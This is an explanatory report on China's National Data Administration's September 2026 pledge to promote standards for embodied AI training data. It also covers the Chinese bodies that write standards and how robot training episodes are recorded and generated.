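# China's plan for standards on the data that train robots

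## What the National Data Administration announced

On 13 September 2026, China's National Data Administration (NDA), the government agency for data policy, said it would promote standards for embodied AI data "at an appropriate time". Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, usually a robot, and embodied AI data are the recordings from which robots learn to act. The statement was one clause in a short notice about a meeting with companies and research institutes. As far as public reports show, no standard or draft had followed by early December 2026.

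### Embodied AI and the recordings behind it

*具身智能的关键挑战和技术*, a review by 郝, 汤 and 郑 from Tianjin University, describes embodied intelligence as an agent's ability to deal with its surroundings in real time through a physical body, and to learn as it perceives and acts. Such an agent differs from a chatbot mainly in that its decisions are actions that change the real world. The body need not look human, and *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) includes drones and vehicles. It also reports that China has embraced the field as a critical route to artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human ability), while many American and European scientists and companies see large language models as the best route.

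At the World Robot Conference in August 2026, two robot arms with grippers, made by the Shenzhen company X Square Robot, sorted parcels of random size, shape, material and weight with no human at the controls. 杨, 郑 and 王 (2026), in *具身智能进入务实新阶段*, an article in a Chinese financial newspaper, put the top speed at 1,816 parcels an hour.

A robot of this kind runs on a trained model, called a policy, that turns what the robot senses into movements. A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the soft parcels in the left bin", and outputs arm movements.

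The training data comes in episodes, each a recording of one attempt at a task from start to finish. For example, an episode might begin when a robot arm starts moving towards a parcel and end when the parcel is in the bin or has fallen on the floor. *数据局座谈会要求摸清"用数需求" 物理AI爆发前数采环节或先行* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 东方财富网, lists what the record must align in time: the instruction, the observations of the surroundings, the robot's own state, the control actions and the result.

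The timing matters because one common training method teaches the robot to copy a person's demonstration. Each moment of the recording holds an observation *o* (images, joint positions, perhaps touch), an instruction *l*, and the demonstrator's movement *a*. Training adjusts the policy π until its output π(*o*, *l*) is close to *a* across all the moments of all the episodes. If the camera runs a fraction of a second behind the arm, each *o* is paired with the wrong *a*, and the policy learns the wrong pairing.

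Developers of language models could copy much of their text from the internet, but hardly anyone has put joint positions and grip forces online, so somebody has to stage and record the episodes used to train robots. People in the industry told 杨 and colleagues that the supply of this data falls far short of need.

### Standards, and the agency that wants them

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as what terms mean, which units and file formats to use, or which tests a product has to pass. Suppose one company logs the angle of a robot's elbow in degrees, another logs it in radians, and a third buys recordings from both. For the same bend, the two sets of numbers differ by a factor of about 57. The buyer can convert them, but only if the sellers wrote down which unit they used. A shared standard would save the buyer this work if both sellers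 followed it, but many standards are voluntary.

China already has some standards for robot data. For example, *具身智能语料库建设导则*, guidelines from Shanghai's AI industry association on building collections of embodied AI data, took effect in November 2024.

The NDA, headed by Liu Liehong, coordinates the building of data infrastructure and the sharing, development and use of data. It also regulates the digital economy, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *National Data Administration*. The agency routinely works on general data standards. CGTN (2026) reported that in late April 2026 it launched an online "data standards semantic service platform" to speed up standardisation during China's 2026–2030 five-year plan.

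### From Liu's May speech to the companies' request

Liu had linked robots, data and standardisation before 2026. When he visited two Chinese robotics companies on 19 June 2025, he promised to prioritise high-quality datasets for embodied AI and to help companies speed up standardisation, according to SMM's *Liu Liehong* (2025), a report from a metals-market news service.

Liu returned to the subject on 31 May 2026, in a speech at the World Intelligence Expo. According to Xinhua's *National Data Administration* (2026), he described high-quality datasets as a foundation of the "perception-decision-action" loop, in which a robot senses its surroundings, chooses a movement, carries it out and senses again. He said that a robot's ability to adapt and work on its own in real surroundings depends on several kinds of training data, including visual, tactile and audio data. He wanted to advance embodied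 AI through "robust data engineering", a phrase Xinhua does not define. He probably meant something similar to the systematic collection, governance and use of data from production lines, equipment and quality inspections that he asked for in the same speech.

The firm news in the speech was a plan for datasets across all industries, with six lines of action:

- strengthening foundations and expanding capacity
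- tackling bottlenecks in annotation, the work of adding descriptions to raw data
- improving quality and efficiency
- enabling industrial applications
- enhancing management services
- unlocking the value of data

The National Data Administration had already published a draft of its *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) for comment in April, and it released the final version on 8 June. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the draft, says the draft treats data as a growing bottleneck, particularly for AI systems that interact with the physical world. But Xinhua's account of the speech contains no promise of a standard for robot data. The remark about a shift towards "standards-based practices" came from Zong Jianshu, an analyst at Changjiang Securities, who was speaking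 about datasets in general.

The companies made their request at the end of August. The public account in English is *China data regulator weighs industry proposals on AI, data infrastructure* (2026), a summary of an official statement. MLex, a regulatory news service, published the summary on Monday 31 August and dates Liu's remarks to "Saturday", which was 29 August. That date fits 钛媒体's *国家数据局局长刘烈宏在贵州省调研数据要素市场化配置改革工作* (2026), which places him in Guizhou province on 28 and 29 August, during a national big data expo. The meeting may well have been there, though MLex gives no location.

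Seven companies from the AI, computing and data sectors attended. MLex names three of them: ModelBest, Infinigence AI and X Square Robot. The participants asked for public data infrastructure for embodied AI, common data standards, and rules for measuring tokens (the small units of text or other data by which AI companies measure how much their models are used). They also wanted high-quality industry datasets and coordination of computing resources across regions. Liu said the agency would consider the proposals and give companies a larger part in policymaking, standards development and pilot programmes.

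On the same Saturday, the agency announced that it would extend its data-labelling pilots to 32 more cities, for a total of 39. The new pilots would cover sectors including embodied AI, according to MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026).

Stan (2026), in *China's data regulator plans standards for embodied AI*, writes that the NDA's September statement came ten days after seven companies had asked for "exactly that". The companies made their request on 29 August, twelve days before the September meeting and fifteen before the statement. The ten-day gap is between MLex's article and the meeting. The companies also may not have asked for exactly that, because MLex's wording ties "for embodied AI" to the public infrastructure, and the common standards may have been for data of every kind. Of the three companies that MLex names, only X Square Robot makes robots.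 The request may still have prompted the agency to act, but Liu had spoken to robot makers about standardisation more than a year earlier, so the order of events is weak evidence that it did.

### The meeting of 10 September and the notice of 13 September

Liu chaired the September meeting himself. His deputy Xia Bing attended, as did the head of the agency's department for digital technology and infrastructure. The fullest text is in 每日经济新闻's *国家数据局局长刘烈宏主持召开具身智能座谈会* (2026), a news item from the Chinese business paper whose English name is National Business Daily. It lists nine organisations:

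- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence
- Lightwheel (光轮智能)
- the online retailer JD.com
- Shendu Jizhi (深度机智)
- the Shijingshan humanoid robot data training centre, in Beijing
- Galaxea (星海图)
- X Square Robot (自变量)
- the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center

The list ends with the character 等, which can mean "and others" or just close a list, so it may be incomplete. None of the nine listed is a standards body. X Square Robot is the only company reported to have been at both the August and September meetings. JD.com has an interest as a user of robots. The head of its retail arm's embodied AI business told 杨 and colleagues in August that the group has more than 3,600 warehouses with plenty of work for robots, but that the robots still need to become faster and more accurate.

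The September meeting was about how data can help embodied AI develop, and participants gave "opinions and suggestions" on it. The agency did not disclose these, although a summary of the requests made at the August meeting is public. ChinaTechNews' *National Data Administration Convenes High-Level Symposium* (2026) credits the participants with the observation that the industry is growing fast and needs large amounts of varied, high-quality data, but the Chinese text presents it as the agency's own.

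The notice came out three days later, on a Sunday morning. 第一财经's *国家数据局：适时推动具身智能数据标准建设，积极支持企业加大数据投入* (2026) appeared at 10:54, 钛媒体's *国家数据局局长刘烈宏主持召开具身智能座谈会* at 10:57, and 每日经济新闻's item at 10:58. The three texts are almost identical, and two of the outlets credit the agency, so the wording is very likely the agency's own.

The NDA makes all its commitments in one long sentence. In a close translation, the NDA will focus on problems, follow the industry's direction of development, and strengthen scientific planning and guidance. It will "promote, at an appropriate time, the building of embodied AI data standards" (适时推动具身智能数据标准建设). It will also guide local data authorities to carry out related work in an orderly way, to promote the industry's healthy development, and actively support companies in increasing their investment in data.

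The NDA worded its clause on standards cautiously. It used 推动, to promote or push forward, which can cover work done by others, rather than 制定, the usual verb for drafting a standard. It also used 适时, "at an appropriate time", which lets the agency decide when to act. Liu was firmer about standards for tokens two months later. 每日经济新闻's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景 健全词元计量计费、质量测评等标准规范* (2026) reports that in a speech on 20 November he said the agency's next steps would include improving standards for token metering, billing and quality assessment, without adding 适时. One adverb is limited evidence, but the contrast suggests that the agency regards robot data as less ready for standards than tokens are.

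English-language reports dropped much of this caution. Stan, citing Bloomberg, says the regulator "will write standards for the data that trains robots". ChinaTechNews keeps "at an appropriate time" but says the agency will roll out "standardized data frameworks", which also implies that the agency itself will produce finished standards. The headline in 第一财经 keeps the original phrase in full and also mentions the support for companies' spending on data.

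The two other promises are just as open to interpretation. "Related work" (相关工作) could mean applying the future standards or running local projects on robot data of any sort. Stan reads it in the first sense, but the Chinese allows both. The agency named no sum or method of spending, so "support" could mean grants, public purchasing or only encouragement.

The agency attached no document to the notice, set no date for a draft or finished standard, and named no committee to write one. It did not say what the standards would cover, such as file formats, sensor accuracy or the labelling of episodes, or whether they would apply to video of people and computer simulations as well as recordings from real robots. It also did not say whether anyone would have to comply. A company that collects robot data therefore had no new rule to follow on 14 September, but it had reason to expect that its formats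 might one day have to match those of others.

### After the announcement

Local work began first, on 25 September, when Hangzhou, Guiyang, Pudong in Shanghai, Yongchuan in Chongqing, and Baoding jointly started a mechanism for cooperation between their embodied AI data-labelling bases. The NDA coordinated the selection of the five as pilot cities for data labelling, according to 证券时报's *具身智能数据标注基地协同机制启动*. The two-sentence report does not cover whether the bases will label data in the same way, as a standard would require.

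The agency held a meeting on industry datasets on 28 October, but 东方财富网's account of it does not mention an NDA standard for robot data. The report of Liu's November speech in 每日经济新闻 does not mention one either. No restatement of the plan or draft was in public view by early December, so the September notice is still the only text of the plan.

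## Who writes the standards and what force they have

The September notice did not specify what kind of standard the NDA wants or which committee would write it. Both matter to a robot company, because Chinese standards differ widely in force and at least three official committees already deal with data for robots.

### Kinds of standard

The letters at the start of a Chinese standard's number show what kind of standard it is. The main rules on standards are in the Standardization Law, which China's legislature revised in 2017.

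| Prefix | Kind | Issuer | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB | Mandatory national standard | The State Council, or an authority acting for it | Nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails it |
| GB/T | Recommended national standard | Standardization Administration of China (SAC) | Voluntary |
| GB/Z | National guidance document | SAC | Voluntary; often for technology that is still changing |
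| SJ/T, YD/T | Industry standard for electronics (SJ/T) or communications (YD/T) | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Voluntary |
| T/ | Association standard | An industry association or similar body | Voluntary |

Mandatory standards are for health, the safety of people and property, national security, the environment and basic economic and social administration. A rule on when a robot must stop before it hits someone would fit, but a rule on how to log the angle of its elbow probably would not. Every known standard on embodied AI data is voluntary so far. A company may still have to follow one, for example if a customer's contract requires it.

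Press reports sometimes mislabel the type of standard. *具身智能标准落地 数据质量成新胜负手* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, lists a standard on the quality of embodied AI datasets among several "national-level" standards in force from 1 November. Its number, YD/T 6771-2026, marks it as an industry standard. The mistake hardly matters to a company deciding whether it must comply, because both types are voluntary. But the law provides for industry standards where no recommended national standard covers the subject. If the NDA's committee later produced a recommended national standard (GB/T) on dataset quality, the ministry would probably have to decide whether to keep, narrow or withdraw its own.

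### From proposal to published standard

A national standard starts as a proposal, which usually reaches SAC through a ministry or a technical committee. If SAC accepts the project, it adds the project to a plan and gives it a number. For example, a planned standard on basic data terminology is numbered 20255407-T-907, where the first four digits give the year and the T marks a recommended standard.

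A drafting group then writes the text and publishes it for comment, normally for at least 60 days. *数据政策Digital Policy*, a page of notices on a Shanghai government site, has a call for comments on 22 draft national standards, including the one on terminology. The group revises the draft, and the members of the technical committee vote on it. At least three quarters of them have to take part, with two thirds of the votes in favour and no more than a quarter against. SAC checks and approves the result, then issues the standard. The authorities review it at least every five years and keep, revise or withdraw it.

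Rules in force since March 2023 generally allow 18 months from the plan to the submission of a finished text for a recommended standard, and 24 months for a mandatory one. These limits don't include the time SAC takes to approve the text. If SAC approved a project for a recommended standard on robot data in January 2027, the finished text would be due around July 2028. Some projects take much longer. In November 2025, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, listed a maturity model for citywide digital transformation as still in development, although the model's project number begins with 2021.

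The national committee for data standards, TC609, also publishes what it calls technical documents, which are quicker to issue than national standards. It uses them where an industry need is urgent or the subject is still exploratory. In slides on the committee's work, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (2025) counts 59 under way and 26 issued about a year after the committee began. Four of those issued cover how to build, format, classify and test the quality of "high-quality datasets". By November 2025 the committee was turning the three on format, classification and quality testing into national standards and drafting another on annotation. A first text on robot data could well follow the same path, which would give companies something usable long before a GB/T.

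Associations can move even faster. Shanghai's AI industry association formed a group on 25 April 2025 to draft a standard for evaluating embodied AI data, according to the drafting notes for *具身智能数据评测方法* (2025), and had released a draft for comment by mid-November.

Guidelines issued quickly can soon need revision, however. The association published its guidelines on building collections of embodied AI data on 16 November 2024, and less than four months later, by early March 2025, the drafters had applied to revise them. In their notes on the revision (2025), they explain that some indicators and content were missing and that the guidelines no longer fully met the industry's needs. This is a fair argument for the NDA's "at an appropriate time", and for guidance documents, which under rules from 1998 come up for review within three years instead of five.

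### The data agency's committee

TC609 is the obvious committee to write the standards in the NDA's plan. China set it up in October 2024, and the NDA supervises its daily work. Liu Liehong chairs the committee, and his deputy Xia Bing is a vice-chair. The China Electronics Standardization Institute runs the secretariat. By its account the committee proper has 88 members, and in November 2025 it had six working groups, covering overall matters, data governance, circulation and use, digital transformation, data technology and data infrastructure.

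The committee works from *国家数据标准体系建设指南*, a guide to the national data standard system that six government bodies issued in 2024. The guide calls for more than 30 basic data standards to be written or revised by the end of 2026. One branch of the system covers the collection and processing, annotation, and synthesis (artificial generation) of training datasets. The guide describes all three in terms of training large models and does not mention robots, though robot data would fit naturally in this branch.

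At its plenary meeting on 5 January 2026, TC609 adopted a target of at least 80 national standards and technical documents for the year, including at least 30 priorities, according to SESEC. The total for 2025 was 48. These figures are not comparable with the 30 in the guide because they include technical documents, which are quicker to produce.

The same work plan, issued eight months before the NDA published its notice, included research on standards for embodied intelligence. The committee's leaders met again on 30 July and promised a second list of needed standards, with the most urgent first, and a better supply of standards for high-quality data, according to 钛媒体's *全国数据标准化技术委员会2026年第一次主任委员办公会召开* (2026), which does not mention robots.

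摩根商研所 (2026), in *从"采得多"到"用得上"*, a column on the technology site DoNews, reports that TC609 formed a drafting group for embodied AI data standards on 10 November. According to the column, the group is called WG7 and its first task is preliminary research, which comes before a formal project. No other public report seems to confirm this, and MIIT has a committee whose data group is also called WG7, so the columnist could have confused the two. But the report is probably right, because the ministry's group was already meeting in July, the column gives TC609's full name, and seven is the next number after the committee's existing six groups. If so, the NDA's plan has a group to write the standards but still no draft.

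### The industry ministry's committees

MIIT had a claim to this subject before TC609 existed. The *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which MIIT wrote with three other agencies, call for more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026. They list embodied AI as a key technology and separately provide for standards on data acquisition, labelling, governance and quality. All four agencies also signed the data guide a few months later. Nobody seems to have specified which plan covers which standards for training data.

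In December 2025 the ministry set up a technical committee for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, MIIT/TC8. On 28 February 2026 this committee released a "standard system" in six parts:

- basic matters common to the whole field
- brain-like and intelligent computing
- limbs and components
- complete machines and systems
- applications
- safety and ethics

More than 120 institutes, companies and users worked on the standard system, according to CGTN's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026). The part on computing covers the whole life of data and the training and deployment of models. CGTN's headline is misleading because a standard system lists the subjects on which standards exist or should exist, and does not itself set requirements that a company could comply with.

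The committee also has its own data group. NavInfo, a digital-map company, leads it and organised its first seminar in Shaoxing in July 2026, according to 新浪科技's *工信部TC8数据标准工作组成立 首届研讨会成功召开* (2026). In August the ministry published a draft national guide to humanoid robot standards, which aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028. Xinhua's *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (2026) gives the comment period as 25 August to 23 September. The NDA held its meeting and published its notice during that period, and the ministry's plan covers much of the same industry.

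Another committee, SAC's national committee for information technology, issued its documents first. Its AI subcommittee handled GB/Z 218.1-2026, on the quality of real-world embodied AI data, and GB/Z 220-2026, on platforms that generate such data. 章 and 戚 of Zhejiang's quality-science institute, one of the main drafters, announced the first of these in *标准赋能向新而行具身智能领域国家标准发布* (2026) on 12 September, one day before the NDA's notice. The notice does not mention it, but the timing may help to explain the agency's caution, because the agency was promising standards in a field where SAC's committee had just issued some.

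The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, also plays a large role. It led the drafting of YD/T 6771, with more than 40 organisations taking part, according to 摩根商研所. Its experts also explained YD/T 6770-2026, a related standard on benchmark tests for embodied AI, to the press. The ministry approved that standard in March, and it took effect on 1 June. In a People's Daily report, *具身智能领域首份行业标准发布*, 刘 (2026) calls it the first industry standard for embodied AI and adds that an international version is under way.

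These bodies overlap in membership. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which runs TC609's secretariat, also helped lead both GB/Z documents. Tianyi Digital Life, a telecoms subsidiary, said in an August 2026 company notice that it belongs to four of MIIT/TC8's working groups and helps write standards for the national robot committee (TC591) and the Shanghai association. Because of this overlap, the committees' texts seem more likely to duplicate one another than to contradict one another outright.

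### Standards on embodied AI data as of early December 2026

The entries below come from press reports, company articles and drafting papers, not from SAC's online register. The table gives the last publicly recorded stage of each association draft, and the association may have finished some of them since.

| Document | Issuer | Status | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/Z 218.1-2026, data quality, part 1: real data | SAC | Issued by 12 September 2026 | Day of issue |
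| GB/Z 220-2026, data generation platforms | SAC | Issued by 24 September 2026 | Not reported |
| SJ/T 12250-2026, data collection | MIIT | Issued in the first half of 2026 | Not reported |
| YD/T 6771-2026, dataset quality and its evaluation | MIIT | Issued in the first half of 2026 | 1 November 2026 |
| T/SAIAS 018-2024, building collections of embodied AI data | Shanghai AI industry association | Issued; revision began in March 2025 | November 2024 |
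| Data format for humanoid robot task datasets | Shanghai AI industry association | Comment draft, April 2025 | None |
| Quality evaluation of humanoid robot datasets | Shanghai AI industry association | Comment draft, April 2025 | None |
| Methods for evaluating embodied AI data | Shanghai AI industry association | Comment draft, November 2025 | None |
| Guide to building training grounds for embodied AI data | National standard | In preparation, September 2026 | None |
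| Standards under the NDA's plan | Probably through TC609 | Preliminary research, November 2026 | None |

Huawei Cloud said in September that it was helping to lead five further national standards, including the training-ground guide. Three of the five had passed review and were awaiting approval, but the guide was not among them.

Outside China, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) opened a project on general requirements for humanoid robot datasets, ISO/AWI 26264-1, on 9 January 2026, according to *Humanoid robot datasets*, a page from the German standards body DIN. AWI means that ISO has approved the work item, so that standard is also at an early stage.

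### Where the plan overlaps and where it could add something

More documents cover quality than any other subject. They include GB/Z 218.1, YD/T 6771, two of the Shanghai drafts and TC609's general document on testing the quality of datasets. Another quality standard from the NDA would give companies one more text to compare, unless it replaced some of these. Collection and generation each have a document already, and a training-ground guide is being prepared.

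The case for the NDA is stronger on formats. None of the four national and industry documents in the table is mainly about a common file format, though any of them may include clauses on one. The Shanghai association has drafted a data format for humanoid robot tasks (2025), but an association standard has no special standing outside the companies that adopt it. TC609's format document covers datasets in general.

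胡 (2026) reports in *具身智能数据"狂飙"，但还未完全实现模型验证*, an article for 第一财经, that several robot makers complain that the data on sale varies in quality, partly because collectors follow different standards. Xi Yue, a co-founder of the robot company 星动纪元, said that the company gives suppliers its own collection standard and format before they start. This works for one buyer, but a supplier with five such buyers may have to prepare the same kind of recording in five ways.

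The other likely gap is trade in data, which is close to the agency's usual work. 摩根商研所 describes a sale in January 2026 in which the Hubei humanoid robot innovation centre and the robot maker AgiBot traded several thousand hours of recordings of tasks such as picking up cups and folding clothes. The column calls it the first sale of embodied AI data between companies in China, and complains that nobody can explain why one hour of data costs several times as much as another. TC609 already has projects on how to describe a data product and evaluate its quality. A version for robot data could require the seller to state which robot made the recording, how a person controlled it and how many attempts failed. Buyers could then compare offers, though the standard would not set a price.

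The NDA has the least power to change the number of committees. It could ask TC609 to adopt the existing documents by reference and write only what is missing, which would be sensible. It is unclear whether the NDA will do so, since the September notice did not refer to any existing standard.

### Companies as authors

Companies write much of the text of these standards, and the NDA wants them to. SESEC reports that in November 2025 Liu asked TC609 to prioritize innovative private companies with core technology and let them lead the drafting. So his August 2026 promise to give companies a larger role in developing standards continued existing practice.

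Huawei Cloud led the drafting of both GB/Z documents together with the China Electronics Standardization Institute, the company Humanoid Robot (Shanghai), the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, Beijing University of Technology and others. More than 50 organisations took part. Huawei Cloud also sells CloudRobo, a platform for synthesising and annotating robot data, developing models and testing them in simulation. In a promotional article of 24 September, *具身智能有了国家标准* (2026), the company presents CloudRobo as the technical foundation of the standards it has contributed. It also recommends that robot companies choose a public cloud and follow the standards, and that cities build their training grounds on a public cloud.

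As evidence, the same article cites a customer, the Shanghai humanoid robot innovation centre, which runs its data collection on CloudRobo. Huawei Cloud also names the centre as a joint leader of GB/Z 220. The organisations that led this document on data platforms therefore included a seller of such a platform and one of its users.

None of this proves that GB/Z 220 favours CloudRobo. Testing that would require checking whether a rival platform could meet the document's requirements without redesign. Having 50 drafters offers some protection, since competitors and research institutes could object, but the number of drafters is poor evidence of who wrote which clause. The lead drafters usually have the most say over a first text, and the others react to it.

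Sellers of data have a similar interest in the documents on quality. The Beijing centre helped to lead GB/Z 218.1, and it has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of recordings to outside customers, according to 胡. The centre and Galaxea both attended the NDA's September meeting. Galaxea helped to draft the Shanghai guidelines of 2024 alongside AgiBot, whose subsidiary 觅蜂 has collected more than a million hours of data. A company in this position gains if the standard's description of good data fits what it has already recorded. But people who have recorded that much know which faults ruin an episode, and a committee without them would probably write a worse standard.

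A 摩根商研所 column argues that companies that help draft the standards may get their own way of describing data adopted across the industry, while the rest have to learn it or pay to convert their data. It says the costs could put some of the absent companies out of business. That seems too strong, since nobody has to follow the standards, but converting data does cost money, and this falls hardest on small collectors that cannot spare an engineer for working groups.

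A company that helps write a standard can also gain from patents, because it may hold rights over a method the standard specifies. On the covers of its drafts on data format and dataset quality (2025), the Shanghai association asks commenters to send details of any relevant patents they know of.

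## How robot training data are recorded and generated

Robot training data come from recordings of robots, recordings of people and computer simulations. Recordings made by a person steering a robot fit that robot best, but they cost hundreds of yuan an hour, so companies keep looking for cheaper sources. Most cheaper sources leave out some information, which engineers have to estimate or do without.

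### What an episode contains

At a technology show in Fuzhou, a worker in a virtual-reality headset taught a robot to pick up a paper cup, as China Daily (2026) reported. Suppose the robot also has to put the cup on a shelf. A full record of one attempt would look roughly like this (the values are invented):

| Part | What it holds | In the cup task |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The task in words | "Put the cup on the top shelf" |
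| Camera frames | Images from the head and both wrists | The cup, the gripper, the edge of the shelf |
| Robot state | Measured joint angles and gripper opening | Elbow at 62 degrees, gripper 7 cm open |
| Force and touch | Motor torque, pressure on the fingertips | Pressure rises as the fingers meet the cup |
| Commanded movement | The target sent to each motor | Elbow to 64 degrees, gripper to 6 cm |
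| Timestamps | When each reading was taken | 4.210 seconds after the start |
| Outcome | Success or failure, ideally with the reason | Cup upright on the shelf |

A gripper's commanded position can differ from its measured position. Suppose an operator tells the gripper to close to 6 cm around a cup that is 7 cm wide. The fingers stop at 7 cm and press against the cup. If the recording keeps only the measured position, a policy trained on it learns to bring the fingers to the cup without squeezing, and the cup slips.

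Zhang Lihua, a Fudan University professor who also runs a technology company, told Science and Technology Daily that a proper recording of a grasp needs force feedback, touch and the continuous change in motor torque as well as images (管 and 张, 2026). Buyers often ask for less. Beijing's economy and information technology bureau published *高质量数据集需求清单*, a list of datasets that companies want. An entry for teleoperated robots in logistics lists video, instruction text, movement trajectories and robot state, and one for dexterous hands adds touch and point clouds, which are three-dimensional maps of surfaces. An entry for grippers in the bureau's third list for 2026 includes force feedback and error labels.

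The differences make some sense, because a robot that moves boxes needs fingertip pressure data less than one that handles paper cups. But a buyer cannot add missing force readings later. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* that humanoid robot data record an interaction and should not be treated as isolated digital items. They are working on the ISO standard for humanoid robot datasets, which had reached a working draft by June 2026.

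### The size of an hour

Two entries in the first Beijing list ask for at least 30 frames a second. For three cameras, one hour then comes to:

3 cameras × 30 frames × 3,600 seconds = 324,000 frames

An uncompressed colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes about 6.2 megabytes, at 3 bytes a pixel, so an hour of recording from three cameras at 30 frames a second would fill about 2 terabytes. Compressing the video to 8 megabits a second for each camera, a reasonable rate for video of this size, reduces the total to about 11 gigabytes. The other readings take much less space. A robot that stores the position, speed and torque of 16 motors 200 times a second, at 4 bytes a number, adds about 140 megabytes an hour.

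A few dozen robots recording together can produce more than a terabyte of data a day, according to *具身智能训练场研究报告* (CAICT and two partners, 2026), a study of training grounds, which are facilities where robots or people repeat tasks to produce data. The figures above are consistent with this, since thirty robots recording for six hours at 11 gigabytes an hour each would produce about 2 terabytes.

The streams also run at different speeds. China's first national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect in April 2027, require a robot to update its information about its own body at least 200 times a second, according to Beijing Daily's *从"各说各话"到"同尺可比"* (2026). The standards cover robots rather than data, but at that minimum rate and 30 camera frames a second, six or seven body readings arrive between one image and the next. A recorder that keeps only the reading nearest to each image may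 discard the brief jump in force when the cup touches the shelf.

### Teleoperation

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot remotely while the robot's own cameras and sensors record the session. The operator may wear a headset and hold two controllers, wear an exoskeleton, or move a small "leader" arm that the robot's arm copies. The recorded movements are the robot's own, so nobody has to translate them to another body.

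Cost is the main drawback. CAICT cites an estimate of about 275 yuan per usable hour in a large operation, including labour, the setting and equipment wear. A small operation can pay several thousand yuan per hour. Sellers ask about 300 to 1,000 yuan an hour for data from real robots and 100 to 300 yuan for data recorded without one, according to 摩根商研所.

Collectors at the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center's base work shifts of about eight hours, including time spent arranging props and tidying. The head of the base, Xia Hualin, told Hu that a day produces around six hours of recordings, of which three or four pass three quality checks. If the cup task takes 20 seconds, three and a half hours of usable recordings contain 630 episodes.

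The work is also repetitive. CAICT cites a Business Insider report on Tesla's data collectors, who follow detailed manuals and sometimes repeat one simple action for weeks. Robots need paths and speeds that differ from those of everyday human movement, so collectors have to learn how to move for the recording.

Some robot makers doubt that these recordings prepare a robot for a job. Zhang Yufeng, founder of the robot company 无界动力, told 胡 that collectors move slowly because they have no production target to meet, and that copies of shops and factories lack the randomness of real ones. The first problem seems easier to fix because a manager could set a pace, but hurried collectors would probably spoil more episodes.

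The second complaint has already changed some companies' plans. *具身智能迈向2.0* (喻, 2026) reports that Beijing's first training centre for humanoid robot data had suspended operations by late August. A manager at RealMan, its early operator, called the suspension an upgrade and said the centre's roughly ten million recorded clips still came from what was essentially a laboratory.

### Recording people without a robot

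A person can put a cup on a shelf faster than a teleoperated robot can, and companies can record the person without using a robot. They do this in several ways, which differ in how much work it takes to convert the person's movements into a robot's.

The collector picks up the cup with a hand-held gripper, a tool shaped like the end of a robot's arm. Sensors record how far the gripper opens, where it is and how it turns, and some grippers also record touch, depth and sound. A set costs tens of thousands of yuan, compared with hundreds of thousands for a humanoid robot. The recording has no joint angles, because there was no robot arm. Software has to work out which angles would put a given robot's gripper in the same place. Sometimes no angles would, for example if the person reached further than the robot can.

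CAICT rates data from such tools as hard to transfer to a robot, but one of its own examples suggests that this depends on the tool. Tsinghua University's RDT2 model was trained on more than 10,000 hours of recordings from homes. The collectors used the same model of camera as the one on the end of the robot's arm, and a matching gripper. The trained model then ran on different robots without further training, and did better than π0.5, a well-known model from the American company Physical Intelligence, at jobs such as folding clothes and clearing a table.

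First-person video is cheaper still. *谁在赚机器人的「学费」？* (降噪NoNoise, 2026) describes Gao Bo, a mother in her fifties in Shandong, who films her cooking and cleaning on a phone for six hours a day and earns 20 yuan an hour. Filming in homes raises both privacy and technical questions.

A video like hers shows the cup moving but contains no data on robot state, force or commands. Software first has to work out how the camera moved, then estimate each finger's position in three dimensions, then convert the hand's path into a path for a gripper. An error at any step adds a movement to the data that the person didn't make. Zhang Yufeng complained to Hu that suppliers differ in how accurately they estimate where the hand's joints are.

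Buyers have become stricter about recording equipment. Yao Maoqing, chairman of the data company 觅蜂, told 喻 that early in 2026 a company could still sell recordings made with a phone or an action camera. By the second half of the year, he said, customers were settling on 60 frames a second, 1080p images, paired lenses and depth data. The higher frame rate doubles the number of frames per camera in the calculation above.

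Motion capture records the movement of the whole body. An optical system tracks the person with many cameras around a room. It is precise, but costs from several hundred thousand to about a million yuan and works only in that room. An inertial suit costs less and works anywhere, but its sensors measure changes in motion rather than position, so small errors add up and the recorded position drifts. Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026) describes people in motion-capture suits folding laundry and smoothing bedsheets. At the Beijing centre's base, motion capture also sets the benchmark for how precise and smooth a robot's movements should be, according to Beijing Bulletin's *Data drives embodied intelligence at robots' training base in Beijing* (2026).

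Both systems record a human skeleton. Fitting that skeleton to a robot with shorter arms or fewer joints can distort the movement or produce one that the robot cannot perform.

Developers often train a policy broadly on recordings of people (pretraining), then use recordings from the actual robot to teach it particular tasks and how that robot's motors respond (post-training). CAICT reports that NVIDIA used 20,000 hours of first-person video to pretrain its robot model GR00T N1.7, and that the GR00T N1 models learned specific tasks from robot data.

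### Logs from robots at work

Robots already in use can record training data as they work. Their logs include successes, failures, awkward conditions that nobody thought to stage, and the moments when a person took over. If a robot keeps knocking a cup against a shelf that is slightly too high, the log contains both the mistake and the correction.

Some evidence suggests that such logs are valuable. In a system called LWD, AgiBot and the Shanghai Innovation Institute fed data from working robots back into a policy. CAICT reports that the average score for completed steps on long tasks was nearly 50% higher than with training on demonstrations alone. This gain reflects the whole method, including how the system learned from the logs, and not just the data.

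CAICT rates robots at work as the most expensive source of training data, and says that only small pilots produce such data so far. Getting robots into workplaces is difficult because customers will not accept a robot that fails too often, but the robot needs to work there to improve. Xi Yue of Robotera (星动纪元) told Hu that a robot might have to score 70 out of 100 before it starts work, and could then improve to 90 or more on the job. In one parcel-sorting project, moving from a trial to larger numbers of robots took several months.

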